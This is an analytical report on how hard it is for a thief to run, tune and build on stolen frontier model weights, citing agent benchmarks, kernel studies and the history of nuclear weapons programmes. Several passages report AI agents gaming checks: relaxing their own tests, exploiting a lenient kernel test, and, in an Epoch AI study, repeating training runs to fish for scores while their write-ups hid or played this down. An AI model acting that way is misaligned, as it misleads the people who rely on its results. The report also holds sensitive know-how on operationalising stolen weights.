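Few people have the skills to port, tune and fine-tune a very large model, and a thief may not be able to hire any of them. AI systems could supply some of those skills. The thief could use a publicly available commercial model, an open-weight model on private machines or, eventually, the stolen model itself.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish the work its researchers give them. An agent succeeds only if it finishes without human intervention. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

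| Work given to the agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% from August to mid-October |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% from August to mid-October |

OpenAI described an earlier version of the method in a September post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The human hours are also estimates. OpenAI updated the method for the November report and warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better delegation could explain part of the rise.

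The 25% figure bears most directly on stolen weights, because a thief has to write serving code if no public engine supports the model. It could understate the thief's chances, because OpenAI needs code fit for a huge public service, while a thief can accept a slow version with few functions. An agent that writes most of the code before a person steps in also counts as a failure. The figure could also overstate the thief's chances, because OpenAI's agents could build on the company's existing serving code and took their instructions from people who knew what to ask for. In the six months before the September post, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

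Agents seem to be better at keeping machines running. OpenAI's staff report that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers. At Anthropic, Claude has diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents could therefore help a thief who has a cluster but few staff, though this evidence comes from the companies' own accounts and concerns systems that their engineers had already built.

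These agents are also expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. The professional attacker RAND describes, who has a budget of $10,000, could afford about four days at that rate.

### Adding features to a public engine

*SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026), from Nvidia, provides an independent check on the 25%. It tested agents on 53 changes that SGLang's engineers had completed since December 2025, including twelve that added support for new models or hardware. Each agent received the code as it stood before the change and an instruction, typically about 200 words long. Hidden tests checked whether the agent's version worked. The engineers' own solutions typically changed 553 lines in seven files.

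The two best of 11 models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each passed 75% of the time. At a slightly lower setting, Opus 5 passed 74% of the time at an average cost of $9.89 per task, so even RAND's amateur with $1,000 could pay for about a hundred attempts. Both models were available to the public, and OpenAI has since built stronger ones.

The gap between 75% and 25% probably comes from differences in the tasks. Williams and colleagues needed tasks with a clear goal, a known solution and reliable tests, and only 53 of 156 candidates qualified. Each task also had to run on a single H100 or without an accelerator, whereas a stolen frontier model would need at least a whole server. The 75% is therefore a fair guide to well-defined additions to a public engine, but probably too high for getting an unfamiliar model to run across many chips.

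A thief might not want to use a commercial service, because the provider can monitor requests and close accounts. Open-weight models avoid that risk but are somewhat less capable. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed on 55% of single attempts and solved 74% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, though the user would still have to work out which attempt was right.

Williams and colleagues also had to block web access. In a trial without the block, all three models they tested looked up the engineers' actual solutions. Web access could help a thief whose model resembles a published one, since the answer may already be online, but it wouldn't provide solutions for parts that are new and secret.

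### Kernels and unfamiliar chips

Agents can also write kernels, but results differ greatly between models. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that a frontier model wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of a set of basic problems, compared with 30.4% for the best open-weight model. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) reports a similar spread on operations from real AI services, from 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 46.2% for the open-weight GLM-5.1. A thief who avoided commercial services would therefore be at a greater disadvantage in writing kernels than in general work on a serving engine.

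Correct kernels are often slow, which matters mainly to someone serving many users. In the second study, the best model's kernels reached only 10.7% of the hardware's theoretical maximum speed.

Models do much worse on chips that are rare in their training data. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, by Chun (2026) of the cloud company Fluidstack, describes a way around this for an accelerator from the Korean company FuriosaAI, which has a new and sparsely documented programming language. AI agents first wrote and checked their own summary of the documentation, ran small experiments to measure the chip, and recorded which programs its compiler would accept. They then tried many designs, using quick checks to reject bad ones before using scarce time on the chip.

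After 12 days, the agents' three kernels for a 12-billion-parameter model ran 9.3 times as fast as the official versions. Each took at most 25% longer than the chip needs just to read the weights, so they could not get much faster. This is strong evidence that agents can learn to program an unfamiliar chip. But three kernels are only a small part of a complete port, the model was far smaller than a frontier model, and the agents had official kernels to start from. Chun also had to design the system of agents, which takes specialist skill.

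### What people still have to supply

Agents can also write a complete serving engine from an empty folder. *VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) used separate agents to plan, write code, check that the results were correct, and measure speed. On an H100, the agents' engine for a small Llama model roughly matched vLLM's speed after 60 rounds of changes.

A harder test used four AMD MI300A chips and a 397-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The agents started with a simple PyTorch implementation that produced 12.8 tokens a second. Their finished engine produced about 2,240 tokens a second, counting only output that arrived within set time limits. That is 2.3 times the output of a version of SGLang that Kamahori and colleagues had ported and tuned. The agents drew on a library of notes that the researchers had compiled from existing engines and research papers.

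The people involved wrote little of the engine, but they supplied everything the agents needed to check whether it worked, some of which a thief would lack.

| What people gave the agents | Whether a thief would have it |
|---|---|
| The weights | Yes |
| A reference version of the model, slow but assumed correct | Only with the developer's code, or after rebuilding the model from the weights |
| A program that compares the new engine's answers with the reference | Not until there is a reference |
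| A speed test that resembles the intended use | Yes, since this is easy to write |
| A description of the hardware and the finished product | Yes |

The main obstacle is the lack of a reference to check the agents' code against. A reference lets agents try thousands of changes and discard those that alter the answers. They can still write plausible code for a guessed design without it, but they have no direct way to tell whether the guess is right. Reconstructing a model's design from its weights alone is the hardest part of running a stolen model, and it has the least evidence because none of these studies asked agents to do it.

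*EngineAgent* (2026) describes agents that add new models to engines for phones and similar devices. Before a new model arrives, the agents build and test their procedures on models that the engine already supports. A thief could rehearse in the same way on an open-weight model, to confirm that the chips, network and testing tools work before trying the stolen one. Any remaining fault would then probably be in the code for the stolen model.

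### Whether an unskilled user would notice a mistake

A common objection is that AI gives little help to people who cannot check its work. An inference engine with a subtle fault still produces fluent text, so an amateur might never learn that the model should be performing better.

Several results support the objection. On the 19 SWE-Serve tasks that included a test of a live model, 69.4% of the agents' solutions passed all the other tests, but only 45.9% passed the live test as well. So about a third of the solutions that passed the other tests failed the live one. On a task to add a mixture-of-experts version of Google's Gemma 4, the code passed every other test but failed to serve the model correctly in 16 of 33 attempts.

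Tests of single kernels can be even more misleading. The standard test in Agarwal and colleagues' study accepts small errors, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes when the correct answers are all close to zero. This was possible on 4 of 60 problems. Two AI-written kernels benefited from the flaw before the researchers caught it. One of them appeared to run 283 times as fast as normal because it filled in only 0.3% of its output.

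Agents can also cheat on their own tests. Kamahori and colleagues warn that an agent that both writes and checks code may relax the standard to get a difficult change accepted. They therefore use a separate agent to check the code, which starts fresh each time and looks for tricks such as storing the answers to known prompts. The agent that writes the code cannot edit the test or the reference.

However, public tests, such as sets of mathematics or science problems with known answers, can catch many faults without any expertise. The live tests in SWE-Serve caught the failures by sending requests to the running model, much as an amateur could do with public questions. Some faults don't need a test. In *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026), 30 of 32 incorrect kernels failed to compile, which produces an error message that anyone would notice. But in *KernelBenchX* (2026), about five in six of the compiled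 kernels from one kernel-writing system were wrong, so compiling is weak evidence that a kernel works.

Public tests work best on a model that is already sold to the public, because its developer has published scores to compare with. If a stolen copy scores 60% where the developer reported 90%, even an amateur can see that something is wrong and tell an agent to keep looking for the fault. With an unreleased model, 60% might be the right score. Public tests also tend to use short questions sent one at a time, so they can miss faults that appear only in very long conversations or when many requests run at once. Nor can someone tell from a low score alone where the fault is, and it may be as trivial as truncated answers.

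An amateur with good AI agents would probably notice a wrong routing rule that ruins the output, but could easily miss a fault that lowers scores on difficult reasoning by a few points. How much a missed fault matters depends on what the model is used for. A slightly damaged frontier model may still be good enough to help with a cyberattack, but a state that stole the weights for research would lose some of the advantage it wanted from them.

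### When the stolen model can start to help

A stolen frontier model can't help with the engineering until someone has it running, so the first working copy depends on people, other models or both. This is a weaker barrier than it was a few years ago, because models that anyone can rent already write good serving code. The providers of these models might also struggle to spot the thief, since questions about adding a model to an inference engine look like ordinary engineering.

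Even a very slow first copy of a stolen model could, within days, begin improving the engine that runs it. In SWE-Serve, four configurations that each passed 64% of the time generated between 61,000 and 98,000 tokens per task. At 12.8 tokens a second, the speed of Kamahori and colleagues' starting version, a stolen model would generate that many in roughly one and a half to two hours, not counting the time to read the code. At one or two tokens a second, the speed of DeepSeek V4 Pro on AMD chips on its release day, it would need between 8 and 27 hours.

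The first version has to be correct, or nearly so. A faulty copy of the model does worse engineering than the original, and its mistakes could lead it to overlook the fault that causes them. Using another model to check the first version would be safer. Once that version works, it becomes the reference that the thief lacked, and agents can compare every faster version with it.

From then on, the stolen model helps with tuning only if it is better than the models the thief could already use. If the model is already on sale, its only advantages may be privacy and freedom from account controls. An unreleased model could offer a real gain in skill, but tuning has limits. Expert work made K3 about 2.5 times as fast on Nvidia chips before drafting, and even a better engineer can't push a chip past the speed at which it reads memory. Thieves with unfamiliar chips would gain the most, because their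 first version might run at a hundredth of the speed the hardware allows.

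## Why using a stolen model is easier than building the next one

A thief with a working copy may also want to train a successor, a new model at least as capable as the stolen one. This takes tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to pass on in writing. Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that people know things they cannot tell. For example, he could say that he knew how to ride a bicycle, but not how he kept his balance. He thought a skilled person relies on many details while attending to something else, and can't describe the details they know only in this way.

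The sociologist Harry Collins began studying tacit knowledge in laboratories in 1970, with a group that was trying to copy a new type of laser (Physics Today's *Q&A*, 2021). He later studied Russian scientists' measurements of the Q of sapphire, which describes how slowly vibrations in the crystal die away. Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat the measurements, and Collins blames at least part of the delay on a failure to pass on the know-how (*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, 2001).

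Tacit knowledge can also be built into a product. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first it worked only for the one technician in each laboratory who had "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine for it, and users need training only on the machine.

### Copying the atomic bomb

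Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie republished in *Knowing Machines*. They argued that if nobody designed or built such weapons for perhaps two generations, the skill might die out, and anyone who then wanted a bomb would have to reinvent it, even with the old drawings.

Some of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought the design would be easy once there was enough plutonium, and the first plans provided for about 40 people. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered around 3,000, and many of them were working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty people from American weapons laboratories. The interviewees said that training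 a new designer took five to ten years. One had tried to write a secret textbook of bomb design and given up.

The remaining evidence comes from later attempts to build a bomb.

| Programme | What it started with | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs | Took four years, slightly longer than the original project |
| Britain | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos | Took five years |
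| Livermore, the second American laboratory | Access to Los Alamos's documents | Its first two tests failed, partly because it tried a new kind of design |
| Pakistan | A proven Chinese design, according to US officials | Took several years to master one part of it |
| Iraq | Purchased equipment, software and published research | Had no bomb after about 15 years |

But the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all built nuclear weapons, and their first tests seem to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that most of these programmes had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Their interviewees had an interest in stressing human judgement, because many opposed a ban on nuclear tests. A state can also learn some of the same skills from civil nuclear power. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore compare tacit knowledge to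 friction, which slows things down without preventing them. Dennis similarly calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper.

### From bombs to models

Most of these programmes had information about a bomb but still had to build one. A stolen training recipe would be information of that kind, like Fuchs's diagram. Stolen model weights are closer to a finished bomb, and the thief can copy them and use them as often as they like.

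This difference suggests an argument that Banerjee and the RAND researchers each make in part:

1. Training a successor takes a lot of tacit knowledge.
2. The weights contain the result of the developer's work, but little of the knowledge behind it.
3. Running a model takes mostly published methods and shared software.
4. A lack of tacit knowledge therefore slows a thief who wants a successor much more than one who only wants to use the model.

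The first premise is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty kinds of task in a frontier company's research, which gives an idea of how much there is to know. But nobody has measured how much of this knowledge is tacit and how much is merely secret. A secret can be easy to pass on. Experts whom RAND consulted said that some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle in Polanyi's example, is hard to put into words even when nobody is trying to hide it.

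Competition between developers also suggests that know-how spreads quickly. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, and that people who change jobs take secrets with them. If tacit knowledge were a strong barrier, the gaps would probably be wider. But those competitors already employ people who have trained large models. The first premise is therefore much stronger for a criminal group or a state with no AI industry than for China, which has several experienced developers.

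The third premise is true of models with familiar designs, because serving engines such as vLLM let non-specialists run them. It is less true of models with new architectures. Adding support for Kimi K3 to serving engines required help from its designers, which a thief would not have.

Mistakes in running a model are usually easier to correct than mistakes in training one. Someone could write down a missing formula needed to run the model, and once a test version exists, an engineer can try another guess in minutes or hours. A bad choice in training may show up only after weeks of computing. An unfamiliar architecture would also make a successor harder to build, unless the thief started with a known one instead.

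Serving a model at scale is a partial exception. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list two relevant kinds of secrets worth protecting: methods for making models run faster, and "scaffolding", the software around a model that helps it do more. Lacking these would hamper a thief running thousands of agents much more than one running a few.

### What the weights leave out

The second premise is the strongest of the three. Much of what a developer needs for its next model leaves little or no trace in the finished weights.

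| What a successor needs | What it involves | What the weights reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Which text to use, how to clean it and in what proportions to mix it | At most, fragments of text that the model has memorized |
| Failed experiments | Which ideas the developer tried and dropped | Almost nothing |
| Scaling choices | How to divide computing power between a larger model and more data | The model's final size, but not how much data it saw or how the developer chose |
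| Recovery from unstable runs | When to stop a run, how far back to go and what to change | Almost nothing |
| Training environments | Tasks and automatic graders for reinforcement learning | Some of the resulting skills, but not the tasks or graders |

DeepSeek's spending gives a rough idea of how much work goes on outside the final training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final run of its V3 model, and said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The comparison exaggerates the cost of the experiments, because a company uses the same hardware for several models and for serving customers. But a thief repeating the work would still need far more than the price of one run.

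The second premise may have exceptions. Banerjee suggests that if a developer trained a model on its own internal documents, a thief could get trade secrets by asking the model about them. One of his readers doubted that developers include such material. A thief could easily test this, but would struggle to tell a real secret from a plausible invention.

### What the know-how is worth

RAND's researchers use the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This means the requirement fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year (2^(12/8)). At that rate, a developer whose methods were one year behind a rival's would need about $2.8 billion worth of computing to match the rival's $1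 billion training run. A developer three years behind would need about $23 billion worth.

Those figures overstate the value of one company's secrets because they cover all the progress in the field, including published methods such as the transformer, the basic design of today's language models. They also stop in 2023. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of their current advantage comes from unpublished methods.

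Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some insights are nonetheless worth more than any single model, because a developer can reuse them in many models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Someone who had stolen the idea before its publication could have improved every model they trained afterwards, though the idea alone would not have given them a usable model.

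How long this advantage lasts depends on the insight. RAND's researchers think some insights are useful for only weeks before others discover or surpass them, while some may stay useful for years. They don't estimate the value of particular thefts, and their judgements rest partly on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. The value also depends on who the thief is, although a thief who can't use a training recipe could sell it to a state that can.

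### When the thief takes more than the weights

An obvious objection is that a thief may take code and documents as well. Banerjee thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's secrets too. RAND's researchers think secrets are harder to protect than weights, because secrets are spread across code, messages, documents and people's memories.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that documents alone would not be enough, but training code is more useful than a drawing of a bomb because a computer can carry out its instructions exactly. Soviet engineers had to learn to cast explosives and work plutonium. A thief who also had the data and similar chips might be able to reproduce much of the training by running the code, but would still have to adapt it to a different cluster and decide what to do when a run went wrong. Internal reports on failed experiments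 could save a lot of computing time, though they would not give the reader the judgement of the people who ran them.

A state can also hire that judgement. Dennis describes how the physicist Merle Tuve brought in a graduate of the laboratory that had invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, when he wanted to build one. Employees of AI companies change jobs often, so recruitment may be easier than theft. Losing code, documents and staff together would remove much of the protection that tacit knowledge gives against a capable state. A group without any of the necessary chips would gain much less from the same code, documents and staff.

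### Building on the stolen model

A thief could also train another model on the stolen model's answers, a method called distillation. Rivals already do this through public services, but having the weights makes it easier. The thief can ask as many questions as the hardware allows and can see the probability the model gives to every possible next token. At the speed Openzeka measured for Kimi K3 with 64 users, a single eight-chip server would generate about 150 million tokens of training text a day.

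Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate what distillation can do. DeepSeek's R1 may have learned partly from OpenAI's o1, though he had not seen this proved, and it still scored below OpenAI's best models on various tests. He also expects that a thief would still want the original weights for some purposes. A model that learns only by imitating another will usually be no better than the model it imitates, so distillation is more useful for making a cheap substitute than a successor. But the stolen model could write exercises and grade answers for a new model, which could then improve through practice.

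The thief may not need to train the next model from scratch. Continuing to train the stolen weights would keep most of what the developer paid for, including the results of its data selection and scaling choices, and could produce a successor, at least for some kinds of work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that methods applied after a model's main training can produce large gains at low cost. Reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model takes specialists, but far fewer people and chips than training one from scratch.

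This is the most serious problem for the argument, because it makes using a model harder to distinguish from building the next one. The need for tacit knowledge would still slow a thief who wanted a larger model or a new design, but it would be a weaker barrier to getting somewhat better performance from the stolen model.

### The stolen model as a researcher

The stolen model might also supply the missing know-how. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an early test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models can do a whole research project. Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a new technique for improving a model after its main training, without internet access. It compared their results with those of a recent technique that people had invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.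 Neither model had seen the paper on that technique.

Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described this as done "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. An experienced researcher could catch this by checking the runs, but a thief who was using the model for lack of such a researcher could easily be misled.

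Two newer models did better, but they had probably learned about the human technique in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that technique. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model still fell short of the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both bottlenecks. This suggests that a thief who steals a description of a method may still have a lot of work to do, as the Soviet and Pakistani bomb programmes did.

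This is one task, and agents are improving quickly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, argues that AI already automates a major component of AI research because it does so much of the programming. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that most tests cover narrow tasks whose results are easy to check, while real research involves much more. Both can be right, since a model may program very well and still choose experiments poorly. This gap may not last, because the evaluation group METR reports that the relevant abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

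If a stolen model became a strong researcher, know-how would matter less and chips would matter more, because the model would still need to run experiments. The developer would have the same model and probably more chips, so the theft would remove one of its advantages without putting the thief ahead. Banerjee thinks a model that made research five times as fast would make it much easier for a lagging country to overtake the leader, but the leader's research would already have sped up by the same amount.

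### How quickly a stolen model loses value

In a race between states, a stolen model is valuable only while it is better than what the thief could get legally. A rough way to estimate this is:

useful lead = months until open-weight models catch up − months needed to get the stolen model running

Suppose a state steals a model three months before its release, and open-weight models match it six months after its release. If the state needs two months to get the stolen model running, it can use it for seven months before open-weight models catch up. If an unfamiliar architecture makes the setup take eight months, it has only one. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a delay that seems small compared with the cost of training can remove most of a theft's strategic value.

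Stolen weights would probably give most states an advantage of only months, because they can now download a model that is some months behind the best. That advantage would grow if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. Nevo suggested, in the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris, that stolen weights might be worth years of advantage, which would be plausible for a state whose only alternative was to train its own model.

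A state could make the benefit last longer by using the stolen model early. If the model helped to design better chips or train a good successor, the state would still have those results after the model was out of date.

A single harmful act, however, doesn't depend on being ahead of anyone, as Nevo pointed out. A thief planning one can spend months getting the model to run. Hacking is a partial exception, because defenders can use newer models to find and repair flaws, which leaves an old model with fewer targets. Once an open-weight model can be used to do the same harm, the stolen copy adds little to the danger, though the danger remains.

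### What is worth guarding

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, uses the term "security doomer" for someone who thinks AI systems can't be protected from capable states, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He takes this view seriously. An attacker has to succeed only once, and he cites reports that Stuxnet, the computer attack on Iran's nuclear programme, cost around a billion dollars. Strict security also makes it harder for researchers to share ideas, and a company that imposed it alone could fall behind its competitors.

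Brundage proposes concentrating on protecting the weights. He expects most algorithmic secrets to be too expensive to protect, since a person can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. Weights are enormous, and hardly anyone needs direct access to them, even inside the company, so a developer could let people use a model while strictly limiting what leaves the data centre.

The figures support his point about size. The Kimi K2 system that LMSYS tested generated 288,000 tokens a second, or a little over a megabyte of text. If a data centre limited outgoing data to that rate, copying out a one-terabyte checkpoint would take more than a week. A patient thief might accept the delay, so the developer would also have to inspect outgoing data.

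Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more hopeful about protecting secrets. They think developers can take basic precautions without much difficulty, but agree that keeping out the most capable states would require major changes to how researchers work, and perhaps government help. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much secrecy is worth the effort and disruption.

Brundage's priority makes sense if stolen weights are much easier to use than stolen know-how. Someone with a leaked checkpoint has much less left to do than someone with a leaked idea, who must still train a model. Training requires computing hardware, which Brundage points out governments can control more easily than ideas. But his case is about the security developers could achieve, and the December 2026 security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that they have not achieved it yet.
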